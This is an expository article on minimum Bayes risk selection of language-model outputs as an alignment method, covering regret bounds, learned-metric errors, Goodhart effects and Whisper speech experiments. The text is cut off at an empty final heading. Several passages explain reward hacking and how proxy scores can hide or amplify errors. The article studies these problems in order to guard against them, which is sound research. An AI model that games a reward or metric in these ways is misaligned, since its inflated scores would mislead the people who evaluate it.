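# Minimum Bayes risk selection as an alignment method and how it fails

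## What minimum Bayes risk selection is and why it might align a model

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection is a way of choosing one of a model's possible outputs. The model generates a batch of outputs for the same input, a scoring function compares them with one another, and the user keeps the output that agrees best, on average, with the rest. The method comes from statistical decision theory. Engineers have used it in speech recognition since the 1990s and in machine translation since the early 2000s, and researchers now apply it to large language models, both to pick answers and to make training data.

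Newer uses apply minimum Bayes risk selection to AI alignment, the attempt to make models behave as people want. An output that most of the model's other outputs support seems cautious, but the scoring function determines what counts as support, and in current systems it is often a neural network with errors of its own. Selection might therefore yield cautious consensus answers, or it might hide the scoring function's errors or make them more common.

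### From expected loss to a selection rule

A loss function L(y, y') puts a number on the harm of giving output y when y' was the correct one. For a speech transcript, the loss might be the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to repair it. Nobody knows the correct output in advance, so decision theory weighs every possibility by its probability. The Bayes risk of y is the resulting expected loss, where x stands for the input:

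R(y) = Σ p(y' | x) L(y, y')

The best decision is the output y with the lowest risk. Most recent work replaces the loss L with a utility function, u(y, y') = −L(y, y'), which scores y when y' is treated as the correct answer. The best decision is then the y with the highest expected utility.

As it stands the formula is useless in practice, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, separate the two substitutions that make it workable. Ideally p would be the distribution of answers that people would give. That distribution is unknown, so the model's own distribution takes its place. The sum would also have to run over every possible text, so a random sample from the model takes the place of the sum. (Ichihara and colleagues prove a guarantee for large samples, under certain assumptions.) What remains is the practical rule: choose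 the y that maximises

(1/n) Σ u(y, y')

where the sum runs over n sampled outputs y'. These are the pseudo-references: they stand where a human-written reference would stand if anyone had one.

Minimum Bayes risk selection draws N outputs at random from the model, scores each one against every output in the batch, and keeps the output with the highest average score. Usually the same batch serves as both the candidates and the pseudo-references. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that the pseudo-references should cover the whole range of what the model produces, so that the estimate of risk is accurate, while the candidates should come only from the good part of that range.

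Comparing all pairs takes a lot of compute, because using N outputs as both candidates and pseudo-references requires N² scores. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, used up to 405 samples, which meant 164,025 comparisons per sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence, and comparing all pairs in a pool that size would take over a million scores. Eikema and Aziz also tried scoring 1,005 candidates against only 100 pseudo-references, which took 100,500 comparisons and got higher scores on all three of their language pairs than the full 405-by-405 grid. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, remove weak candidates with a score that takes less compute, then compare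 the remaining ones in pairs.

If high utility means that two outputs are close together, MBR selection picks the output closest on average to all the others. This is the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the other members. Unlike an average of the points, the medoid is always a member of the set, so MBR selection cannot merge the best parts of two answers or improve the one it picks. The comparison with distance is only approximate, because, as Jinnai (2025) notes in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, many utilities are not symmetric, so that u(y, y') differs from u(y', y), and they may break other rules a true distance obeys.

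### Three answers about a bridge

Suppose someone asks a model why a bridge closed, and the model has three possible answers. Answer A, that the city could not pay the staff, has probability 0.40. Answer B, that inspectors found cracks in a girder, has probability 0.35. Answer C, that a girder had cracked, has probability 0.25. Each answer has utility 1 with itself. B and C are close in meaning, so u(B, C) = u(C, B) = 0.8, while A has utility 0.1 with both of the others. Each entry below is a utility multiplied by the probability of the answer used as the reference.

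| Candidate | Reference A (0.40) | Reference B (0.35) | Reference C (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.57 |

MBR selects B, although A is the mode, the single most probable output. Outputs that blame a cracked girder have 60 percent of the probability, split between two wordings, B and C. The utility function gives B credit for its similarity to C, and B beats A when u(B, C) exceeds 0.28. The choice between the staffing and girder explanations therefore depends on how similar the utility function rates B and C, not on why the bridge actually closed.

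If the utility is instead exact match, which gives 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, each answer's expected utility is its own probability (0.40, 0.35 or 0.25), so the method selects A. On a batch of samples, this means taking the most frequent answer, which is majority voting. Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency, a popular technique for language models, is exactly this procedure. The user samples several chains of reasoning, extracts the final answer from each, and keeps the most common one.

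Voting works for short answers such as numbers, but not for longer texts, because samples are rarely identical. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence in their test sets. For 41.5 to 87.3 percent of the sentences, depending on the language pair, all 1,000 were different, so each translation would get one vote and none would win. A graded utility can still pick a winner because it gives candidates partial credit for resembling other samples.

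### How it differs from beam search, best-of-N and quality estimation

The usual alternative to MBR selection is maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which looks for the mode, the single most probable output. No one can search all possible texts, so systems approximate the search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at every step, while beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs and extends each of them. MAP decoding is the special case of MBR that uses exact match as its loss. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) uses this to argue against MAP decoding, because exact match gives a nearly perfect translation the same loss as a terrible one.

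The mode can also be a poor summary of what a model has learned. In Eikema and Aziz's 2020 experiments, the beam search output appeared among 1,000 random samples for fewer than one in ten of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, so it was a rare event under the model's own distribution. Earlier research had found that the most probable translation is often the empty string. When Eikema and Aziz sampled an empty string, it appeared about once in the 1,000 draws. Counts don't distinguish it from other translations that were also sampled only once, but comparing the samples does, because the empty string resembles none of the others. They conclude that MBR suits cases where one trusts the model "in expectation", meaning on average over its outputs, but doesn't trust its mode.

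Like MBR selection, best-of-N sampling starts by drawing N outputs from the model. It then scores each one with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response, and keeps the output with the highest score. Quality estimation (QE) decoding does the same for translation, using a metric that rates each translation against the source text alone. Neither method compares outputs with one another, so N outputs need only N scores.

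| Rule | What it maximises | Compares outputs? | Does the score take the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP decoding | probability p(y \| x) | no | yes, through the model |
| MBR selection | average of u(y, y') | yes | only with some utilities |
| Best-of-N | reward R(x, y) | no | yes |
| QE decoding | quality estimate QE(x, y) | no | yes |

The last column matters because a utility of the plain form u(y, y') does not use the input when selecting an output, even though the model that generated the samples did. If every sampled translation drops the same clause, the samples all agree, and such a utility cannot detect the omission. A QE score could, at least in principle. Best-of-N, by contrast, can select an output that resembles none of the other samples because of one mistaken reward. According to *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025), which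 method does better depends on how good the generating model is relative to the reward model.

### Learned metrics

For a long time the utility was a formula that counted overlapping words. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Such formulas take little compute, but they score good paraphrases too low and agree poorly with human judgement of single sentences. A learned metric is instead a neural network fitted to human ratings. BLEURT and COMET, which recur in this literature, predict the score that a human rater would give a translation. COMET takes the source text as well as the reference, so MBR selection with COMET takes the input into account. Related metrics such as COMET-QE and COMETKiwi need no reference and are used for QE decoding. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues still used this pairing in October 2026, with a 2022 version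 of COMET for MBR and COMETKiwi for QE.

Learned metrics agree with human judgements much better than word counts do, but their developers meant the reference to be a human translation, and MBR selection uses a machine's output instead. Fernandes and colleagues call this a suitable premise if the model is "good in expectation", which is again the assumption that its typical output is sound. MBR selection also inherits the metric's faults. Bertsch and colleagues give the example of BLEU, with which MBR favours shorter sentences. Errors that the utility penalises too little are its blind spots, and they are harder to find in a learned metric than in a formula, whose rules are written out.

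### From speech recognition to language models

Bertsch and colleagues trace the method in language processing to work on parsing in 1996 and speech recognition in 1997. Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne developed it for speech in a 2000 paper. Speech engineers wanted it because they judge recognisers by word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the length of the reference, whereas choosing the most probable sentence minimises the chance that the sentence contains any error. Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore used the number of word edits as the loss. The gain is limited, since Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney report in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR* that minimising expected word errors and choosing the most probable sentence often lead to the same decision.

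In 2004, Kumar and Byrne applied the idea to translation and described it as the selection of a "consensus translation". They took the 1,000 most probable English translations of each sentence in a set of Chinese news stories and re-ranked them under four loss functions. In most cases, re-ranking under a given loss produced the best score on that loss's own measure. For example, re-ranking by BLEU raised the BLEU score from 31.2 to 31.5. A loss built on grammatical structure cut the structural error rate from 69.0 to 68.0 percent, but BLEU fell to 30.7. The differences are small, and some are within the margin of error, but they fit a pattern in which MBR selection improves what its loss measures and may or may not improve other qualities.

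Those systems took their candidates from lists of high-probability outputs. The current form, which uses random samples, dates from the 2020 paper by Eikema and Aziz. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used BLEURT as the utility. Human evaluators rated the selected translations significantly better than beam search output, even though they had much lower probability under the model. Minimum risk training, a parallel line of work, trains the model itself to minimize expected loss. Minimum Bayes risk selection was later applied to language models, first through self-consistency and then for open-ended answers, where the utility is often how similar two texts are in meaning.

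### Why it might align a model

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues make the case most directly in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024). They want to prevent reward hacking, in which the score used for selection rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. When developers train a model on human preferences, they commonly guard against this with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the reference model it started as. Best-of-N has no such penalty, but Jinnai and colleagues argue that the MBR score can serve as one because it measures how close an output is to what the reference model usually produces, and they add it to a reward model's score.

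To check the premise, they drew 128 responses from a Mistral model to each of 1,000 instructions. They turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the similarity of embeddings as the utility. They also measured how far each response lay from the centre of its batch. The MBR score fell as that distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.57 when they measured distance along the two main directions of variation and −0.85 along ten. Some of this correlation is built in, because the score and the distance come from the same embeddings. The more informative finding is that a response's probability under the model was only weakly related to its distance from the centre, so a probable response is not necessarily a typical one.

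The other reason minimum Bayes risk selection might align a model is that averaging reduces the effect of isolated scoring errors. If the utility function wrongly gives one pair of outputs a score of 1 instead of 0, the error raises the candidate's average over 100 pseudo-references by only 0.01. Under best-of-N, a single wrong reward can determine which output is selected. Averaging protects only against errors that vary between comparisons. If the utility function misjudges a candidate by the same amount in all 100 comparisons, the average is off by that amount.

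Both arguments also assume that the model's usual behaviour is worth staying close to. Jinnai's speech study points out that if a model tends to produce sentences that are too short, the centre of its samples will also be too short, and MBR selection will choose it. It is reasonable to hope that MBR selection will align a model when most samples are acceptable and the bad ones are bad in different ways, so that they do not raise each other's scores. If the bad samples resemble each other, MBR selection can choose one of them.

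### Consensus, hiding and amplifying

These arguments lead to three outcomes that can be tested in experiments. *Consensus* means that the selected outputs are more central than random samples and lose rare content, meaning details that only a few samples contain. To test for it, researchers compare selected outputs with random ones and check what is missing. The loss can be good or bad, because a detail found in two samples out of 100 may be an invention or a warning that the reader needs.

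*Hiding* means that the evaluation scores do not show the utility's errors. The risk is greatest when the same metric, or a closely related one, is used both to select the outputs and to grade them. Researchers call the resulting distortion metric interference. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, who used COMET in both roles for their main MBR analysis, warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics. Detecting the hidden errors requires an independent measure, such as human ratings or a direct count of one kind of error.

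*Amplifying* means that selected outputs contain more of the overlooked errors than greedy or random outputs do. Suppose 5 percent of a system's random translations contain a wrong number and the utility barely penalises wrong numbers. If selection raises the evaluation score while 5 percent of the selected translations still contain a wrong number, the score hides the error, but selection has not amplified it. If 8 percent do, selection has amplified the error as well. The selected translations may also be more central than the random ones, with fewer unusual words and rare details, so a single experiment can show all three outcomes.

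## What theory predicts about sampling error, model error and utility error

MBR selection can miss the best output for three reasons: it scores candidates against a limited sample, the sample comes from a model instead of from people, and the utility function may be wrong. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Theory can also predict, before any experiment, which outputs selection will favour when the utility function is wrong.

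### A bound on the regret

Ichihara and colleagues measure the shortfall as *regret*. Let u_h(y) be the expected utility of output y when the references come from people. Let y* be the output with the highest u_h, and ŷ the output that MBR selection picks using n samples from the model. Then

Regret = u_h(y*) − u_h(ŷ)

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the regret does too. Under assumptions discussed below, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

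Regret ≤ 3√((1/n) log(1/δ)) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2WD(human, model)

Here δ is a failure rate that the analyst chooses, and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding that the utility uses.

The term 3√((1/n) log(1/δ)) accounts for sampling error. The error in an average of n scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

The term (36/n)√(d log d) arises because the method selects an output by a noisy score. The output with the highest average may rank first partly by chance, so the proof has to bound the error for every output at once. This is harder when the utility distinguishes outputs along more dimensions.

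WD is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It measures the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. The distance between answers y' and y'' must be at least as large as the change in any candidate's utility when y'' replaces y' as the reference.

In the bridge example, using C instead of B as the reference changes no candidate's utility by more than 0.2, while using B instead of A changes some utilities by 0.9. Suppose people would give answer C 20 percentage points more often than the model does, and B 20 points less often. The distance is then 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the same 20 points moved from A to B instead, it would be 0.18. The distance is therefore much smaller when a model words its answers differently from people than when it gives different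 explanations. It counts twice in the bound because the model may both undervalue the ideal output and overvalue the selected one.

Nobody can compute this distance for real language, since that would require the probability of every possible text. To get a more concrete bound, Ichihara and colleagues analyse a toy model that only repeats |D| answers drawn at random from people. This replaces the distance term with 4√((1/|D|) log(1/δ)), which shrinks as the training set grows. They regard this as an informal worst case, because real models are probably better than a list of training answers. But the bound is too optimistic if the training text differs systematically from what people want, because collecting more of the same text will not remove the difference.

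### What the bound is worth in practice

Jinnai and colleagues drew 128 responses per instruction and compared them using an embedding model with 768 dimensions. For those numbers and a failure rate of 5 percent, the bound is as follows.

| Term | Source of the error | Value | Shrinks with n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3√((1/n) log(1/δ)) | luck of the draw | 0.46 | yes |
| (36/n)√(d log d) | picking a winner by a noisy score | 20.1 | yes |
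| 2WD(human, model) | model differs from people | unknown | no |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is below 20 is uninformative. The two terms that depend on n add up to less than 1 only when there are at least about 2,850 samples. The bound was much closer to the actual regret in simulations by Ichihara and colleagues, but these set d to 4 and used 10,000 artificial hypotheses. They acknowledge that they have not proved the bound is tight.

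The theorem also assumes that the utility is an inner product of two embeddings, u(y, y') = α(y)·α(y'). Similarity between sentence embeddings has this form, but Ichihara and colleagues note that COMET and MetricX do not. COMET uses the source text as well as the two outputs, and it is not symmetric as an inner product is. The theorem therefore does not cover the utilities that matter most in machine translation.

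Another difficulty is that one step of the proof relies on ŷ having a sample average at least as high as that of y*, which is certain only if y*, the ideal answer, is among the candidates. For long texts, a batch of 128 will rarely include it.

The distinction between errors that shrink with n and errors that do not still holds, and the 1/√n rate does not require the embedding assumption. Take K candidates, any utility between 0 and 1 (COMET would qualify after rescaling), and n pseudo-references drawn separately. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then implies that the selected candidate's expected utility is within 2√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)) of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 128 candidates, this bound is 0.37 for 128 pseudo-references and 0.13 for 1,024. These guarantees are loose but still informative,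 and they cover only the comparison with the best available candidate, under the model's own distribution and the utility in use.

Ichihara and colleagues also derive a bound for MAP decoding and conclude that the MBR bound falls faster in several cases. This advantage matters little for large embeddings, because with unlimited training data, d = 768 and δ = 0.05, the MBR bound drops below the MAP bound only at about 138,000 samples. The two bounds also measure different things, since MAP regret is a loss of probability and MBR regret is a loss of utility.

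### When the utility function is wrong

A corollary shows that a faulty utility adds a term 2d·α_err to the bound, where α_err measures how far the faulty utility's embeddings lie from the correct ones. This term does not depend on the number of samples, n.

Its size is less certain. With 768 dimensions, 2d·α_err exceeds 1 once α_err passes 0.00065, which would make the corollary useless for nearly any real metric. But the proof in the appendix supports a smaller term. It ends with the sum of two embedding errors and no factor of d, which is at most 2α_err and exceeds 1 only when α_err passes 0.5. Neither version shrinks with more samples.

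The corollary is a worst case that treats all errors of the utility alike. To see which ones matter, write the error as the learned utility minus the true one, and split it into three parts:

error(y, y') = a(y) + b(y') + c(y, y')

Any error function can be written as the sum a(y) + b(y') + c(y, y'). Here a(y) is the average error for candidate y over all the references that the model might supply, b(y') is the extra error that a particular reference y' adds for every candidate, and c(y, y') is the remainder, which is specific to the pair.

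MBR selection averages each candidate's scores over the same pseudo-references. An error b that depends only on the reference, such as a metric scoring everything too low when the reference is long, therefore shifts all the averages equally and cannot change the ranking. The pair errors c vary from one independently drawn pseudo-reference to the next, so they largely cancel in the average.

Nothing cancels a(y), the part of the metric's error that does not depend on the reference. It might come from a metric that overrates fluent text, and it includes any such error that COMET makes when it compares a candidate with the source text. Selection makes the problem worse because it keeps the candidate with the highest sum of true utility and error, so a large positive a(y) helps a candidate win.

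### A false consensus about the bridge

An error about one pair of answers can also affect a(y) if the model produces that pair often enough. Suppose answer B says a bridge will stay closed for three weeks and answer C says thirty. Neither is much use in place of the other to someone planning a journey, so their true mutual utility is 0.1. The learned utility is still 0.8 because it doesn't account for the number of weeks.

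| Candidate | True expected utility | Average error a(y) | Learned expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.415 | 0.175 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.325 | 0.245 | 0.57 |

With the true utility, MBR selection would choose A. With the learned utility it chooses B, on the strength of support from an answer that contradicts B on the point that matters. The learned utility has created a false consensus. (A is merely the best choice given the model's own probabilities. The correction does not reveal why the bridge closed.)

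Drawing more samples makes the mistake more frequent. With 10 pseudo-references, the learned utility ranks B above A in only about 63 percent of batches, because some batches happen to contain enough copies of A to reverse the ranking. With 100 pseudo-references, sampling noise rarely has this effect, and the figure rises to about 94 percent.

*On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) analyses the regret from choosing a molecule by one measure and judging the choice by another. When the molecule is chosen by similarity but judged by whether it is exactly right, near-duplicates among the molecules raise the bound on the regret. For another pair of measures, the paper proves that the mismatch can be arbitrarily bad.

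### More candidates and more pseudo-references

One batch usually serves as both candidates and pseudo-references, but increasing the number of each has a different effect. Adding pseudo-references makes each candidate's average more accurate, which reduces the noise from c. Adding candidates moves the winner further into the tail of the scores, which increases selection pressure on everything that raises the score, including a(y).

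In a simple model, each candidate's true quality and its error a(y) are independent draws from normal distributions with the same spread, and there are enough pseudo-references that other noise is negligible. The score is then the sum of quality and error, and half of the winner's expected lead over an average candidate comes from quality and half from error.

With 8 candidates, the winner is on average about 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical candidate, and its score overstates that lead by another 1.0. With 128 candidates, both figures rise to about 1.8. An evaluation with the same metric would then show a gain of 3.7, twice the real one, though selection still helps, and helps more with 128 candidates than with 8. With a more accurate metric, whose errors have half the spread of the quality, error accounts for only a fifth of the winner's lead in score.

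This model assumes that error and quality are independent, and a blind spot in the learned utility breaks that assumption. Suppose a wrong number lowers the true utility of a translation by 0.3 and the learned utility deducts nothing. Its quality is then 0.3 lower and its error a(y) 0.3 higher, which leaves the score unchanged. If translations with wrong numbers are otherwise like the rest, they stay as common after selection as in random samples. Selection amplifies the error only if something gives the faulty translations higher scores than the sound ones, such as smoother wording or a resemblance to many other samples. If the learned utility deducts 0.1 instead of nothing, selection will make wrong numbers rarer, though not as rare as a correct utility would.

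### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal model is also optimistic about extreme errors, because it makes them very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for many financial losses.

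In one model, the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and only outputs that score above a threshold are kept. If the error has thin tails, like a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, their average quality eventually falls back to the average for unselected outputs.

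If errors are normally distributed, an output with a very high score most likely has both good quality and a fairly large error, so selection still favors quality. With heavy-tailed errors, such a score most likely comes from a single huge error, which is no more likely to occur in a good output than in a mediocre one.

Thin tails alone are not enough either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but is normally distributed for middling outputs and always zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection finds nothing better than the top of the middling range. A metric that is erratic on ordinary text and accurate on excellent text would behave like this.

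Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails of the reward distribution are in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. Its rewards for strings of random tokens were harder to classify, and a search for strings with extreme rewards found only small ones. This suggests that the errors are thin-tailed but does not prove it, because the researchers observed rewards rather than errors and tested reward models rather than MBR utilities. They suspect that dependence between error and quality, more than heavy tails, explains why strong optimisation against reward models lowered true quality in earlier experiments.

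Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a limit on how fast the proxy score can grow under best-of-N. They study a family of distributions in which a parameter θ sets the weight of the tail. It is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavy ones. The winner's expected reward grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 8 to 128 candidates multiplies that factor by about 1.5 when θ is 2 and by about 5.4 when θ is 0.5. They conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. However, the bound limits only the inflation of the proxy score and doesn't show how much of the winner's score is real. It also doesn't cover power-law tails, which are heavier than any in the family.

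A utility between 0 and 1 limits any candidate's error to at most 1, but an error within that limit can still change which candidate MBR selects. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are faulty but contain a pattern that raises their average utility above that of every sound output. MBR would then select a faulty output whenever the batch includes one, which happens 8 percent of the time with 8 candidates and 72 percent of the time with 128.

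The same limit on utilities restricts how well MBR can guard against errors in a reward model. Jinnai and colleagues add the MBR score, multiplied by a weight β, to the reward. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, two candidates' MBR scores can differ by at most 1, so the added term can offset a reward error of at most β. The more common guard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its reference model, fails differently. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average reward while keeping its divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by giving slightly more probability to rare outputs with enormous rewards.

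### Staying close to the model's samples

The case for MBR as a guard rests on a proposition proved by Jinnai and colleagues. It states that MBR selection picks the output closest in Wasserstein distance to the distribution of the samples, when the cost of moving probability between two outputs is the negative of their utility.

In the proof, choosing y for certain is a distribution with all its probability on y, and the sampled distribution puts 1/N on each of the N samples. Computing the Wasserstein distance normally requires a search for the best way to move probability from one distribution to the other, but here the only way is to move 1/N from y to each sample. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between y and the samples, which is minus the average utility. The output with the smallest Wasserstein distance is therefore the one with the highest average utility.

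In the bridge example, using 1 − u as the cost leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the cost between an answer and itself zero. Answer B is then 0.41 from the model's distribution and A is 0.54 from it, so MBR selects B. If the utility accounts for the number of weeks, B's distance rises to 0.585 and A becomes closer. The proposition restates the selection rule exactly. It guarantees closeness to the model's samples, as measured by the chosen utility, but doesn't show whether those samples resemble good human answers.

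Jinnai and colleagues prefer this distance to KL divergence because KL divergence ignores meaning. For a single chosen output, KL divergence depends only on the output's probability, so two phrasings of the same sentence can count as entirely different. For one instruction, the divergences of 128 sampled responses ranged from 627 to 5,870. The Wasserstein distance counts paraphrases as close, which is usually right, but it can also count "three weeks" and "thirty weeks" as nearly the same answer.

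### Bias and diversity

A different analysis treats each pseudo-reference as a judge who scores every candidate, and MBR selection as the average of their verdicts. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, ask how far this average lies from the quality that people would assign. They show that

squared error of the average = bias − diversity

*Bias* is the average squared difference between the individual scores and the human score. *Diversity* is the average squared difference between the individual scores and their mean. Both are averages over all candidates.

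Suppose people would score a candidate 0.6, and three pseudo-references give it scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The bias, which is the average squared error of the individual scores, is 0.037. The diversity, which is the variance of those scores, is 0.027. The difference, 0.01, is the squared error of the mean score of 0.5. This is lower than the average squared error of the individual scores because their errors partly cancel, and diversity measures the size of that reduction.

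If the utility instead overrates this candidate by 0.3 in every comparison, the scores become 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their diversity does not change, but the bias rises to 0.067 and the squared error to 0.04. An error of type a(y) therefore goes entirely into the bias, and more diverse pseudo-references cannot offset it.

Kamigaito and colleagues argue for increasing diversity, but they also prove that bias limits it. Because a squared error cannot be negative, diversity can never exceed bias and must fall to zero as bias does. The two also share a term, which makes it hard to raise one without raising the other. In their experiments on six datasets for translation, summarisation and image captioning, plain random sampling usually had the highest bias of five sampling methods, but it sometimes gave the best results because its diversity was also high.

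The decomposition doesn't fully explain selection, because it measures how accurate the scores are and selection depends only on their order. Pseudo-references that lower every candidate's score by 0.2 can greatly increase the squared error without changing which candidate is selected.

Results often improve as the number of samples grows, but Kamigaito and colleagues prove that more samples do not always help. If the samples are independent of one another given the answer that people would choose, then adding samples never reduces the total information about that answer, and each new sample adds less than the one before. This fits the flattening curves that experimenters often report. However, the utility may not use all of this information. For example, a utility that is insensitive to numbers will not use evidence that the samples disagree about a number.

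One can also diversify the utility itself. Kamigaito and colleagues trained eight copies of a metric from different random starting points and averaged their scores. With 64 pseudo-references, the COMET score for English-to-German translation rose from 85.9 with one copy to 86.1 with eight. Averaging can reduce even a(y) to the extent that the copies make different mistakes about a candidate, but it cannot remove a mistake they all learned from the same training data.

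These experiments would not have detected such a mistake either. Human ratings of every candidate would have cost too much, so Kamigaito and colleagues calculated the bias using the metric's own score against human-written references in place of the human score. If the metric overrates a candidate whatever the reference, the error appears in both scores and cancels, so the measured bias can be close to zero even for a translation that people would reject.

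## Speech and translation experiments that vary the candidates

Researchers in speech recognition and translation have varied how many candidate outputs they draw and how they draw them. Speech experiments can check MBR selection against a fairly firm reference, since a recording has more or less one correct transcript. Because a sentence has many correct translations, the results of translation experiments depend much more on the metric used to judge them.

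### Speech recognition with Whisper

Jinnai's speech study, published in October 2025 and later revised, mainly uses Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models. For each recording, Jinnai drew up to 64 transcripts and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. Jinnai used BLEU as the utility and word error rate to evaluate the selected transcripts. Using different metrics was meant to avoid metric interference, but the two are still related because both count matching words.

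The main test used 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The figures below are word error rates in percent.

| Method | Whisper small | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Beam search, width 20 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| MBR, 4 samples | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| MBR, 8 samples | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| MBR, 16 samples | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
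| MBR, 64 samples | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Four samples were enough to beat beam search on all three models, and the gains had almost levelled off by 16. These batches are far smaller than the thousands of samples needed to make the theoretical bound on regret informative.

The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline. Jinnai says Whisper is so confident that beam search finds the same transcript at every width, but the error rates reported for the small and medium models change with the width. For the medium model, MBR with 64 samples lowers the error rate by 4.7 points compared with greedy decoding, but by only 1.9 points compared with the widest beam.

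With few samples, MBR did worse than greedy decoding on two models outside the Whisper family. On SeamlessM4T, a speech and translation model from Meta, the error rate was 3.5 percent with greedy decoding, 4.0 percent with four MBR samples and 3.7 percent with eight. A small speech model trained on LibriSpeech showed the same pattern. This is possibly because a handful of random samples may include nothing as good as the greedy transcript. Jinnai describes MBR as competitive or better on both models overall.

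MBR's advantage was robust within the Whisper family. When Jinnai mixed background noise into the recordings at nine levels, MBR had a lower error rate than beam search at every one. With noise as loud as the speech, for example, the rate fell from 8.1 to 5.7 percent. MBR also beat beam search in seven other languages, by margins from 1.2 points in Thai to 4.6 in Arabic.

Changing the utility made little difference to the error rate. On a subset of 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, greedy decoding had an error rate of 4.2 percent, while MBR had 3.3 percent with BLEU, 3.5 with BLEURT and 3.4 with sentence embedding similarity. The embedding utility did best on a measure of semantic distance, but that measure uses the same embeddings, so the result is a small case of metric interference.

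### How much MBR leaves in the batch

On the same subset, an oracle, which uses the reference to pick the best of the 64 samples each time, would have had an error rate of 1.3 percent. Researchers call the oracle's advantage over ordinary decoding the oracle gap. MBR reduced the error rate from 4.2 to 3.3 percent, closing just under a third of the gap. On noisy Japanese speech it closed about a tenth, with a character error rate of 29.1 percent, against 30.5 for greedy decoding and 14.9 for the oracle.

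These figures show that the most central transcript was often not the best one, although no real system can match an oracle. For each recording, Jinnai also correlated the MBR scores of the 64 transcripts with their word error rates. The average correlation was −0.39, so central transcripts tended to contain fewer errors, with many exceptions. MBR still did better than two recent methods that score each transcript separately, neither of which improved on greedy decoding.

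### When the utility gives no signal

MBR selection failed when Jinnai tested it on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, with added noise. The word error rate was 38.0 percent with beam search and 56.8 percent with MBR, and a measure of semantic distance also got worse. MetricX, a learned metric that predicts human ratings of translations, improved slightly, from 2.28 to 2.20 (lower is better), so an evaluation that used only MetricX would have missed the large rise in errors.

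Meetings contain many utterances of only a word or two, such as "yeah" or "hmm". Jinnai found that MBR did much worse than beam search on utterances shorter than six words, and suggests that BLEU is a likely cause. The transcripts "yeah" and "yes" share no words, so BLEU scores them like two unrelated words. When most pairs score zero, the averages barely differ and the choice among the samples is close to random, whereas greedy decoding picks the word to which the model assigns the highest probability.

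This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the comparison of utilities used LibriSpeech, where most utterances are full sentences, so it could not test the explanation. A utility that compared letters or sounds would treat "yeah" and "yes" as a partial match and might avoid the problem.

### When the samples hardly differ

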